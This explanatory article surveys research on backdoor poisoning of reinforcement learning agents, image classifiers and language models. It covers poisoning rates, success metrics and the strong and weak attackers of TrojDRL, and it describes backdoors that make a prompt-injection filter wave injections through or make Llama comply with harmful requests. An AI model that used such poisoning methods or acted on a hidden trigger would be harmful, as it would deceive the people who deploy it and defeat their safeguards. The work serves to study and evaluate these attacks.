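# Limits on backdoor poisoning in reinforcement learning: poisoning rates, tolerance thresholds and rare target actions

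## How a backdoor is planted in a learning agent and how success is measured

A backdoor attack alters part of a model's training data so that the trained model behaves normally unless a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears in its input. Researchers first studied these attacks on image classifiers and later extended them to reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to control something such as a robot arm or a car. A backdoored agent takes one particular action, called the target action, whenever the trigger appears.

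Experiments usually allow the attacker to alter only a small share of the data, mainly to keep the attack hidden. In reinforcement learning, the attacker also faces a difficulty that does not arise with image classifiers, because a reward can only reinforce an action that occurs in the training record. If the agent seldom takes the target action, the attacker has few chances to reward it. Judging how far these limits protect an agent requires some knowledge of how such agents learn and of a few scores that are easy to misread.

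### Reinforcement learning on one example

CartPole is a standard practice task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on it from falling. At each time step the agent receives the *state*, four numbers giving the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. It then picks an *action*, one of the two pushes. The simulator returns the next state and a *reward*, which is +1 for every step the pole stays up. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the pole falls or after 500 steps. A *transition* is the record of one step (state, action, reward), and a *trajectory* is the sequence of transitions in an episode.

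The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its *policy*. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network that takes the state as input and gives a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the *discounted return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. A full 500-step CartPole episode then has a discounted return of about 99, and one that ends after 10 steps has a return of about 9.6.

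Many training algorithms use three further quantities, which *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) also uses to explain its attack. The *value* V of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. Q is the expected return after one specific action in that state. The *advantage*, A = Q − V, is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. Suppose the pole leans to the right, and the expected return is 90 for pushing right and 70 for pushing left. A policy that picks each push half the time has a value of 80 in this state, so pushing right has an advantage of +10 and pushing left has an advantage of −10. The algorithm then makes pushing right more probable, and a larger advantage produces a larger change.

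CartPole's actions are *discrete*, meaning the agent chooses from a short list. Controlling a motor usually requires a *continuous* action, such as a torque anywhere between two limits. CartPole can also be set up this way, with the agent choosing a force between −1 (full push left) and +1 (full push right). Such an agent almost never outputs exactly the same number twice, which matters for the scoring below.

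Algorithms also differ in how long they keep their transitions. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) collects fresh trajectories, updates the policy from them and discards them. Deep Q-Networks (DQN) store transitions in a replay buffer and sample from it repeatedly. The attack in *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) is designed for both, with the altered trajectory going either into the buffer or straight into the next update. Depending on the algorithm, one altered transition may therefore affect training once or many times, although it counts the same in the statistics.

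### What a poisoned transition contains

An ordinary CartPole transition might hold the four readings, the action "push right" and the reward +1. To plant a backdoor, the attacker changes some of these entries. In one backdoor that *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested on CartPole, the trigger replaces the cart's position reading with the fixed value −4.8 and leaves the other three readings unchanged. The target action is a push to the right.

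The attacker uses the reward to tie the trigger to the target action. Kiourti and colleagues set the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action in a triggered state and to −1 if it takes any other. The penalty is as necessary as the bonus. Consider a policy that still pushes left and right equally often in triggered states, leaving later rewards aside. If the attacker gave +1 for every action, the value of a triggered state would be 1 and both pushes would have an advantage of zero, so the agent would learn that triggered states are valuable but not which action to take in them. With +1 and −1, the value is 0, the target action has an advantage of +1 and the other push has an advantage of −1. In CartPole, an unpoisoned step already gives a reward of +1, so only the penalty teaches the agent to prefer the target action. The penalty is enough, since Ma and colleagues used this reward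 rule to get the CartPole agent to take the target action in 98% of triggered states.

*Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by *UNIDOOR*'s lead author, describes two points at which an attacker can make these changes. The attacker can insert the trigger into what the agent perceives, watch which action follows and adjust the reward immediately, or can edit transitions that the agent has already stored. Some attacks also replace the action itself, which is called action tampering.

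### The attacker's two aims

The attacker wants the agent to take a target action when the trigger is present, without anyone noticing the attack. For discrete actions, the first goal is to maximize the probability that the policy assigns to the target action in triggered states. For continuous actions, it is to bring the agent's output as close as possible to the target.

Researchers define concealment formally in different ways. Kiourti and colleagues require the backdoored agent to score about as high as a normally trained one when no trigger is present. Rathbun and colleagues require the value of each state to be similarly close for the two agents. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues require the two policies to give nearly the same action probabilities in every state without a trigger. This is stricter because two agents can reach the same score through different actions, but the paper's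 main measure of stealth uses only the score.

The two aims conflict because one network has to serve both. In tests on six tasks with 38 backdoors, Ma and colleagues found that a larger backdoor reward tends to raise obedience and lower performance on the proper task. Researchers therefore have to report both, along with how much data the attacker altered.

### Counting the altered data

The *poisoning rate* is the simplest of the measures:

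poisoning rate = altered transitions ÷ all training transitions

Kiourti and colleagues achieved their goals on Atari games by altering 20,000 of 80 million states, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. The *poisoning cap* is the highest rate an experiment allows. In *Angel or Demon*, it is 0.4%, or one transition in 250, which is two steps in a full CartPole episode.

Comparing poisoning rates across papers takes care. *UNIDOOR* alters one transition per fixed interval and tests intervals from 16 to 64 steps, which give rates from 6.25% down to about 1.6%, well above the later cap. An attacker can also use a rate far below the permitted one. Rathbun and colleagues poison only while the agent's obedience is below 100%, and on the Atari game Breakout their rate fell to 0.001%. Their budget counts only the states that carry a trigger, but their method also changes the reward of the step just before each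 of them, so the number of altered records can be nearly double the budget.

### Attack success rate and benign task performance

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered states in which the agent takes the target action:

ASR = triggered states with the target action ÷ all triggered states tested

Rathbun and colleagues measure the attack's success by running a normal episode, adding the trigger to every state in it and calculating how often the agent would choose the target action.

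An ASR means little without a baseline. An unpoisoned CartPole agent pushes right about half the time to balance the pole, so an ASR of 50% may reflect no backdoor at all. Kiourti and colleagues therefore also count how often an unpoisoned agent takes the target action. With continuous actions, the baseline can be close to zero. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.000 for normally trained agents in two multi-agent tasks, so an ASR of 50% would be a strong result there.

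The ASR also measures how often the agent obeys the trigger, not how much harm this does. The harm depends on the target action and on how long the trigger stays on. In *UNIDOOR*, the CartPole agent balanced the pole for 495 steps on average without the trigger. With the trigger permanently on, it lasted 10.0 steps when the target action was a push to the left and 10.7 when it was a push to the right. Random pushes keep the pole up longer, for about 18 steps according to the figures in *Angel or Demon*. The *UNIDOOR* results with the trigger are for one that never goes away, and a single wrong push in the middle of an episode may do no harm.

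*Benign task performance* (BTP) is the agent's score on its proper task without the trigger, rescaled so that tasks with different scoring systems become comparable:

BTP = (average episode score − lower bound) ÷ (upper bound − lower bound)

Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. For CartPole, Ma and colleagues give an upper bound of 475, the official target score, and a lower bound of 0, so an agent that averages 380 steps has a BTP of 0.80. In the 2026 paper, the lower bound is the score of a random policy. With a lower bound of about 18 instead of 0, the same agent has a BTP of 0.79. Because of the cut-off at 1, an agent that falls from 500 steps to 475 loses 5% of its score but still has a BTP of 1.000.

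Rathbun and colleagues use a different measure, the benign return ratio, which divides the poisoned agent's return by that of an unpoisoned agent. Its advantage is that it compares the poisoned agent with a real agent instead of an official target, but it is misleading when scores are negative. On Pendulum, a task of swinging a rod upright, a good agent scores about −160 and a random one about −1,377. An agent scoring −320 is twice as far from a perfect zero as the good one, yet its ratio would be 200%. BTP avoids this by subtracting a lower bound first.

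### Why neither score is enough alone

Ma and colleagues compared several published reward rules on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous torques. A rule that adds 10 to the reward whenever the action matches the target produced an ASR of 0.949 but a BTP of only 0.311. The robot had largely lost the ability to run, so anyone who tested it before use would have rejected it. A rule that sets the reward for a match to the smallest positive reward the task can give left the BTP at 0.971, but it planted no backdoor, and the ASR was 0.000.

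The same thing happens in other tasks and with the other measure. Rathbun and colleagues tested an attack on a motorway-merging task that left the return at 100% of normal but succeeded in only 0.2% of triggered states. On a car-racing task, a different attack reached an ASR of 73.0% while the return dropped to 26.6%. That ASR is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 46.7 percentage points, which fits two runs near 100% and one near 20%. It is therefore more accurate to say that the attack works in most training runs than that it works in 73% of states.

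To express both aims in one number, Ma and colleagues in *UNIDOOR* take the harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = 2 × BTP × ASR ÷ (BTP + ASR)

The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. For the Half Cheetah attack that never worked, the ordinary average of 0.971 and 0.000 would be 0.49, but the harmonic mean is 0. For the attack that ruined the robot's running, the ordinary average would be 0.63, compared with a reported harmonic mean of 0.426.

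The harmonic mean of 0.311 and 0.949 is 0.47, which differs from that last figure because Ma and colleagues calculate the harmonic mean for each scenario separately and then average the results. This order can make a large difference. On MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the rule that adds 10 has an average BTP of 0.497 and an average ASR of 1.000. The harmonic mean of those averages is 0.66, but the reported value is 0.498. One would expect this gap if the agent kept nearly all of its driving skill in roughly half of the cases and lost it entirely in the others.

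The harmonic mean also has a weakness of its own, because swapping the BTP and ASR values doesn't change it. A BTP of 1.0 with an ASR of 0.8 and a BTP of 0.8 with an ASR of 1.0 both come to 0.89. The difference matters a lot to an attacker, since a trigger that works four times in five is quite usable, while an agent that has lost a fifth of its performance may never be deployed. A separate condition is needed to assess whether an attack stays hidden.

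### A scoring rule and a stealth condition

That condition is the *clean-performance margin*, the largest loss of normal performance at which an attack still counts as stealthy. Kiourti and colleagues write it as

|R(normal agent) − R(backdoored agent)| < ε₁

where R is the expected total reward without the trigger. Suppose the normal CartPole agent averages 495 steps and the margin is 25. A backdoored agent at 480 passes, and one at 440 fails, however well it obeys the trigger. The formula does not fix the size of the margin. That depends on how closely the victim is likely to check.

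The *tolerance threshold* has almost the same symbol, ε, and nothing to do with concealment. It exists because a continuous action practically never equals the target exactly, so that a strict ASR would be near zero for any attack. Ma and colleagues therefore count a hit whenever

distance between action and target ≤ ε

Of the two quantities, only the clean-performance margin restricts the attacker in order to keep the attack hidden. The poisoning cap does the same, and Kiourti and colleagues add that altered rewards should stay within the normal range. Changing ε in the final scoring affects neither the training data nor the agent's behavior, so the agent's owner would see no difference.

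What it does change is the reported result. Take CartPole with a continuous force and a target of +1.00, the full push to the right. In ten triggered states an invented agent answers with the forces 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.93, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.40. Scored at four thresholds, these same ten answers give:

| Tolerance threshold ε | Lowest force that counts as a hit | Hits out of 10 | Reported ASR |
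|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.975 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 8 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 9 | 90% |

The cart would react almost the same way to a force of 0.94 as to one of 0.96, but at ε = 0.05 only 0.96 counts as a hit. A looser threshold also raises the baseline hit rate, since an agent that picked forces at random from the whole range would hit this target 2.5% of the time at ε = 0.05 and 5% at ε = 0.1.

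The rule is stricter with several motors because the distance combines all their errors. If each of four motors is off by 0.03, the distance is √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06, which counts as a miss at a threshold of 0.05 even though each motor's own error is below it. *Angel or Demon* uses a threshold of 0.1 for Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, and 0.05 for the other tasks. *UNIDOOR* uses 0.05 for every task, so the two papers' success rates on Bipedal Walker are not directly comparable.

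For a fixed agent and a fixed set of test states, loosening the threshold ε can only raise the ASR or leave it unchanged. When Ma and colleagues varied ε in *UNIDOOR*, the combined score did not rise steadily with it. This does not contradict the table, because in their attack ε also determines which actions earn the backdoor reward, so each setting trained a different agent.

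## Why so little data is altered: from image classifiers in 2017 to language models in 2026

Research on backdoors in neural networks took shape in 2017 with two studies of image classifiers. One altered thousands of images and the other as few as five, because they modeled different kinds of attacker.

### The first poisoned image classifiers

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues poisoned MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They copied a share of the training images, brightened one pixel in the corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label and added them to the training set. The resulting classifier's error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than before, and it gave marked digits the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time.

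The attack in *BadNets*, one of the founding papers on backdoors, still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the MNIST training set, or about 6,000 of 60,000 images. The attacker had no need to use fewer, because in this scenario the attacker is a company that a customer pays to train a model. It can do what it likes with the data and the training as long as the finished model passes the customer's accuracy test. The limit on how much data an attacker can influence is older than the backdoor attack. Gu and colleagues noted that earlier work on poisoned training data usually assumed a fixed proportion, and they deliberately dropped this assumption because training a large network is expensive and many users leave it to someone else.

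Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the data and can only add a few images to the training set. They attacked a face recognition system trained on around 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. In the simplest attack, they made five slightly noisy copies of one photograph, equal to 0.0008% of the dataset, and labelled them with another person's name. In all ten trials, the trained system identified the original photograph and every new noisy copy as that other person.

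A trigger that works on any face requires more altered images. With a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, 57 altered photographs produced a success rate of around 90%. Chen and colleagues contrasted such numbers with those in earlier poisoning studies, which often altered a large share of the data, such as 20%.

Each pass through the training data drew 115,470 photographs, and the counts they tested (57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154) are almost exactly 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of that number. Although the paper is remembered for its small absolute numbers, it seems to have chosen most of them as round percentages.

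The percentage also depends on the denominator. The 57 altered photographs were less than 0.01% of the dataset, but they all carried the same person's name. The average person in the dataset had about 470 photographs, so the altered ones would make up about 11% of the photographs under that name.

### How much data an attacker can reach

There are four reasons to limit how much data an attack may alter. Attackers may be able to reach only part of the data, more alterations give an inspector more to find, and they can also harm the model's normal performance. Each of these three reasons applies to some real attackers but not all. The fourth, that a common limit makes attacks comparable, is purely a research convention.

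How much of the training data an attacker can alter depends on who the attacker is. The training company in *BadNets* can alter all of it. So can the attacker in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), who trains a LoRA adapter, a small file of changes that fits a public language model to one task, and publishes it for others to download. This attacker alters few examples for secrecy and to save work. Chen and colleagues had in mind an employee on a data-collection team, or someone who has compromised such an employee. That attacker could add perhaps a few dozen images.

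For outsiders, the main case is text from the public web, which developers collect in bulk to train language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in Wikipedia. That would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public dataset for training language models.

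Both figures are upper estimates of what is possible, and neither was measured in an actual attack. Together, 6.5% and 0.27% also imply that Wikipedia supplies about 4% of the training text, so a dataset with a smaller share of Wikipedia would be less exposed to this method. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who write the smaller datasets developers use to refine a model after its main training, but add that the feasibility of this is less well studied.

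A cap of a few tenths of a percent is therefore a reasonable assumption for an outsider who edits web pages. It doesn't apply to a reinforcement learning agent trained in a simulator, since whoever controls the simulator could alter any share of the data.

### What inspection can find

If someone inspects the data, an attacker has a reason to alter little of it. For a spot check of a given size, the chance of detection depends on the share of the data that is altered. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 randomly chosen photographs out of 600,000 and would recognize any altered one. If 57 photographs are altered, the chance of finding at least one is about 9%. If 6,000 are altered, or 1%, the inspector is practically certain to find one.

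Now suppose a program examines every photograph but has only a 2% chance of recognizing each altered one. It would flag at least one of the 57 in 68% of cases. This result would be the same for a dataset ten times as large, because only the number of altered photographs enters the calculation. (A larger dataset would produce more false alarms, however, which could hide the real ones.)

Both examples assume that an altered item can be recognized, but a simple filter for unusual images that Chen and colleagues tried removed none of the ones they had altered. In other cases the victim cannot inspect the data. The customer in *BadNets* receives only the finished model, and someone who downloads an adapter receives only the adapter file. The attacker then has to hide the backdoor in the model, and altering a small share of the data helps only if it also makes the model look more normal.

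### Whether more alterations harm normal performance

Users reject a model that does its job badly, so an attacker may have to limit how much data they alter even if nobody sees the training data. Some early results support this. In *BadNets*, the error rate on ordinary digits rose as the share of marked images grew.

The effect was small in the face recognition tests and depended on the trigger. The unpoisoned system identified 97.83% of test photographs correctly. When Chen and colleagues used a very faint cartoon image as the trigger, accuracy was 97.13% with 577 altered photographs and 95.59% with 1,154. When they used a pattern of random noise and blended it in more strongly, accuracy was 97.72% with 1,154. The faint trigger probably reduced accuracy more because a photograph with a barely visible trigger is close to an ordinary photograph with the wrong name on it, which interferes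 with learning the faces.

Lelle found almost no harm at much higher shares of poisoned data. A clean adapter classified 95.7% of 116 test prompts correctly. An adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples, about 8% of its data, classified 94.8% correctly, which is one prompt fewer. At the shares that most experiments allow, a loss of normal performance seldom limits how much data the attacker can poison. In reinforcement learning, the choice of reward can matter far more, as it did for the Half Cheetah robot.

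### A common budget for comparing attacks

If one attack alters 5% of the data and another 0.1%, the first may succeed more often only because it alters more data. Researchers therefore have all attacks in a comparison alter the same share of the data, but the outcome can depend heavily on the share they pick.

In the face recognition study, Chen and colleagues blended two kinds of glasses faintly into the training photographs and tested them at full strength. With 57 altered photographs, large purple sunglasses had a success rate above 90%, while large black-framed glasses reached only 7.25%. With 577 altered photographs, both exceeded 90%. Whether the black-framed glasses look much less effective than the sunglasses therefore depends on how many photographs are altered.

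Results under a fixed cap on altered data, such as the 0.4% in *Angel or Demon*, hold for that cap. They are not evidence that a real attacker would face the same limit, or that an attack that fails under it would still fail if slightly more data were altered.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Most caps on altered data are percentages. A percentage is the right unit if clean data dilute the poison, so that an attacker needs twice as many altered examples when the dataset doubles. Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether this holds for language models. Larger models train on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution.

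The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), following a common rule of about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The smallest model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. To separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

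The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team measured success by *perplexity*, which is high when a text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

The attack worked on all the models with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. The following table gives the poisoned share of the data as a percentage. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The last column gives the number of documents an attacker would need to make up 0.1% of the data, a share used in earlier research on the same type of attack.

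| Model | Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 6 billion tokens | 0.0070% | 3,600 |
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion tokens | 0.00030% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

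The attack works in every row, although the share of training data taken up by the same 250 documents shrinks by a factor of more than 40 from the first row to the last. If the attack required 0.1% of the training data, the largest model would be the hardest to attack, because the attacker would have to place 155,000 documents. Souly and colleagues call such volumes unrealistic, which fits poorly with the estimate they cite for Wikipedia, under which an outsider might reach 0.27% of a training set. Their own result makes this inconsistency less important, because 0.27% of 260 billion tokens is about 1,700 times what the attack needed.

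The three counts show only that each model needs between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so the requirement could still grow within this range as the model or dataset gets larger. The runs with 500 documents give finer evidence. In these runs, the backdoor began to work at about the same stage of training for all model sizes, when the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents. The requirement may well grow a little, but not nearly twentyfold.

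### How far the constant number extends

The team checked the result with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data in which 0.1% to 5% of the samples were poisoned. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on, and their share of the data made little difference.

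The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned samples in total when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of steps that include poisoned data, which would make samples less effective when they are crowded into a few steps. They leave this for further study and expect such crowding to be rare in real attacks.

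In another test, they trained copies of Pythia from an early, a middle and a very late stage of training on batches made up entirely of poisoned samples. The attack had a high success rate on all three copies after four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already been trained on. At 1,024 samples per batch, this is about 4,100 poisoned samples, much more than 250, though for a different backdoor and a much denser arrangement. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number of poisoned samples required hardly changes with the amount of clean data, not that 250 are enough for any attack.

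The same pattern appeared in *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

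The make-up of the clean data limits this finding somewhat. The researchers included equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests with a proper refusal, and increased only the number of harmless instructions. Their results therefore show that unrelated clean data do not dilute the backdoor. The experiments did not test whether many additional refusals would dilute it, which matters to defenders because they can choose what clean data to add.

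Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not show that a backdoor from the main training phase survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In their small-scale test, it did not. Earlier studies disagree on this point. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the team had arranged the poisoned samples. The team tested only a few simple behaviours and said that complex ones might require more data.

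They nevertheless conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because larger datasets offer more places to insert a poisoned document while the number required stays almost the same. This is a fair reading of the evidence on learning for the range they tested, but an extrapolation for models well above 13 billion parameters. It also assumes that attackers can write to the sources of the additional data, which would not be true if a developer expanded a dataset with licensed books.

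### A steep rise in fine-tuned adapters

Lelle's preprint of May 2026 uses a much smaller dataset, with 546 clean examples plus between 0 and 50 poisoned ones. The adapters in this study turn a language model into a filter against *prompt injection*, text that tries to override a model's instructions. The filter labels each prompt as an injection or as benign, and the backdoor makes it label any injection as benign if the trigger phrase comes first. The main experiments used Qwen 2.5, an open language model, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

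| Poisoned examples added | Relative to the 546 clean examples | Success rate, 1.5 billion parameters | Success rate, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 2.7% | 31% | 96% |
| 19 | 3.5% | 56% | not tested |
| 23 | 4.2% | 92% | not tested |
| 25 | 4.6% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for the smaller model at 5, 10 and 25 examples, and for the larger model at 25, come from single training runs. The others are averages of three runs.

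In the smaller model, eight more examples turn an attack that works a third of the time into one that nearly always works. Results within this range also vary considerably by chance. At 22 examples, the average success rate was 69%, lower than at 20 or 21, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between runs. Raising the cap from 2% to 5%, a difference of only about 16 examples, would make the attack look unstoppable instead of harmless.

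The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples. Lelle's summary understates the number needed, since it reports a 58% success rate with five examples, which was the best of three runs; the other two reached 3% and 15%. The average success rate passes 50% between five and seven examples, or roughly 1.1% of the clean data, not below 1% as the paper claims in one place. Even so, the difference between the two models at 15 examples is too large to be chance.

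This result is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that larger models are no safer, but it doesn't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters. The clean dataset always had 546 examples, so the two rose together. One way to test them separately would be to mix 23 poisoned examples with 5,460 clean ones. The number would be the better predictor if the success rate stayed near 92%, and the percentage would be if the rate fell sharply.

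The thresholds also depend on the set-up. With 25 poisoned examples, an adapter with half the usual *rank*, which limits how complex its changes to the model can be, reached an average success rate of only 53%. A different trigger phrase reached 79%. On Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the same 25 examples produced success rates ranging from below 30% to about 90% or higher across runs. The figures of 2.7% and 4.2% describe one model, one task and one trigger, so they can't serve as general safety limits.

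### Which unit to use

The number of poisoned examples needed varies much less across studies than the percentage. The smaller Qwen adapter needed 23 poisoned examples, or 4.2%, for a reliable backdoor, and the 13-billion-parameter model needed at most 250 documents, or 0.00016%. The counts differ by a factor of 11 and the percentages by a factor of about 26,000. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a percentage alone is a poor guide to whether an attack will work.

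The number of altered examples needed also varies. In one test with a face recognition model that had already learned from clean photographs, Chen and colleagues needed 11 altered photographs with one trigger and 1,154 with another to get a success rate above 90%. Whether a model can learn a backdoor depends on the number of altered examples, the trigger, the behaviour and the model, while the chance that a spot check finds those examples depends on their share of the dataset. Readers can judge both if a study reports the count, the share and the size of the dataset.

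In reinforcement learning, a low poisoning rate can therefore still amount to many altered transitions. A cap of 0.4% allows 4,000 in a training run of one million steps and 40,000 in a run of ten million. If agents behave like language models in this respect, the longer run lets the attacker alter far more transitions than the attack requires.

Reinforcement learning agents may not respond to poisoning as language models do, because altering a transition often has less effect than altering a document. In all the experiments on images and text described here, the attacker wrote the desired answer into every poisoned example. An attacker who can change only an agent's observations and rewards cannot write in the target action, and may use many of the permitted alterations on transitions in which the agent took a different action.

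## 2019 to 2023: the first attacks on reinforcement learning agents, with and without control of actions

In 2019, Kiourti and colleagues compared an attacker who can put the target action into the training record with one who must wait for the agent to take it. In their preprint, they presented the work as the first backdoor attack on a deep reinforcement learning agent. In the 2020 conference version, they limited the claim to A3C, then a leading training algorithm, and acknowledged an earlier attack on a navigation agent with a memory. That agent sometimes acted on its backdoor when no trigger was present.

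### One altered state in 4,000

The agents learned to play six Atari 2600 games (Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber) from screen images. The trigger was a grey square of three by three pixels in the top left corner, where it should make no difference to the game. The attacker put the trigger into 20,000 of the 80 million training states, or one in 4,000, at regular intervals.

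Kiourti and colleagues wanted few alterations, a small margin in clean performance, and a normal agent that played about equally well with and without the trigger, a grey square. Without the last condition, an agent's poor play with the trigger might come from a weakness that every agent shares.

Kiourti and colleagues require altered rewards to stay within the normal range, but they use a scale from −1 to +1, so an altered reward of −1 or +1 always counts as normal, even in a game that never gives it. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the player can only gain points, so a −1 would look suspicious to anyone who knew this and checked the rewards. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later reported that earlier attacks, which relied on rewards far outside a task's natural range, fail once the victim enforces that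 range.

The agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was on the screen, and played as well as normal agents when it was not. In Breakout, a normal agent played for an average of 613 states before losing a life, and the two agents with a targeted backdoor lasted 660 and 621.

The timing of the alterations mattered as much as their number. On Breakout, the attack failed when Kiourti and colleagues altered 20,000 states in one block, whether at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of training. The blocks probably failed because they passed through too few updates of the network. When alterations are spaced at regular intervals, nearly every altered state falls into a different update, and these updates continue until training ends. After an early block, the agent also sees tens of millions of ordinary states, during which it can lose the backdoor. Souly and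 colleagues saw a similar effect when they concentrated poisoned samples in a few training steps of a language model.

Altering more states did not help either. With one million altered states, or 1.25%, the agent failed to learn Breakout at all.

### The strong and the weak attacker

The *strong attacker* trains the agent on the victim's behalf, like the training company in *BadNets*, and can change states, actions and rewards. In 10,000 of the 20,000 poisoned states, this attacker makes the agent take the target action and sets the reward to +1. In the other 10,000, the attacker makes the agent take some other action and sets the reward to −1. The game executes the action the attacker chose, so the next state follows from that action.

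The *weak attacker* controls only the environment, such as a simulator in which a client trains an agent. This attacker inserts the trigger, sees which action the agent takes, and sets the reward to +1 for the target action or −1 for any other. The client can watch the training, so the weak attacker has more reason to make few alterations.

### Why the agent needs penalised actions as well as rewarded ones

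Both attackers use penalties even though they want to teach only one action, because a reward of +1 for every action would give each action an advantage of 0, as in the CartPole example.

Always forcing the target action and rewarding it with +1 achieves little more. If the agent's estimate of the state's value starts at 0, the first example has an advantage of +1. As the estimate rises to 0.5 and then 0.9, the advantage falls to 0.5 and then 0.1, and learning gradually stops.

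Now add the penalty, again leaving later rewards aside. If the agent takes the target action with probability p, the value of the triggered state under the weak attacker's rule is

V = p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The target action then has an advantage of 1 − V = 2 − 2p, and every other action has one of −1 − V = −2p. Under the strong attacker, the value settles at 0 regardless of the agent's policy, because half of the examples have a reward of +1 and half have a reward of −1.

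| Rewards in triggered states | Value of the state | Advantage of the target action | Advantage of any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for every action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak attacker, agent takes the target action 1% of the time | −0.98 | +1.98 | −0.02 |
| Weak attacker, 25% of the time | −0.50 | +1.50 | −0.50 |
| Weak attacker, 90% of the time | +0.80 | +0.20 | −1.80 |
| Strong attacker | 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

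An agent that chooses evenly among the four actions of Breakout learns quickly from the weak attacker, since one poisoned state in four produces an advantage of +1.5. An agent that takes the target action only 1% of the time learns slowly. It already expects a reward of about −1 in triggered states, so another −1 barely changes its behavior. The target action has a large advantage but occurs only once in 100 poisoned states. The strong attacker avoids this problem by supplying the target action.

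An experiment on Breakout supports the calculation. When Kiourti and colleagues gave only rewards of +1 and left out the penalties, the attack failed.

They also used this effect in an *untargeted* attack, meant to make the agent act at random when it sees the trigger. The attacker replaces the agent's action with a randomly chosen one and gives a reward of +1 each time, so that no action looks better than another. This took 80,000 to 320,000 altered states, depending on the game, or 4 to 16 times as many as the targeted attack.

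### How the two attackers compared

To compare the attacks, Kiourti and colleagues started each game from a random point, kept the trigger on the screen and counted the states until the agent lost a life. The conference version gives the averages for five games.

| Game | Strong attacker | Weak attacker | Normal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 | 27 | 822 |
| Qbert | 34 | 35 | 570 |
| Seaquest | 33 | 40 | 274 |
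| Space Invaders | 75 | 140 | 221 |
| Crazy Climber | 423 | 483 | 664 |

In Breakout, about 20 states pass between two hits of the ball, so both agents tend to miss it almost at once. The strong attacker's agent failed sooner in every game, but usually by a small margin. The gap was widest in Space Invaders, where the standard deviations were above 90 states for both attackers.

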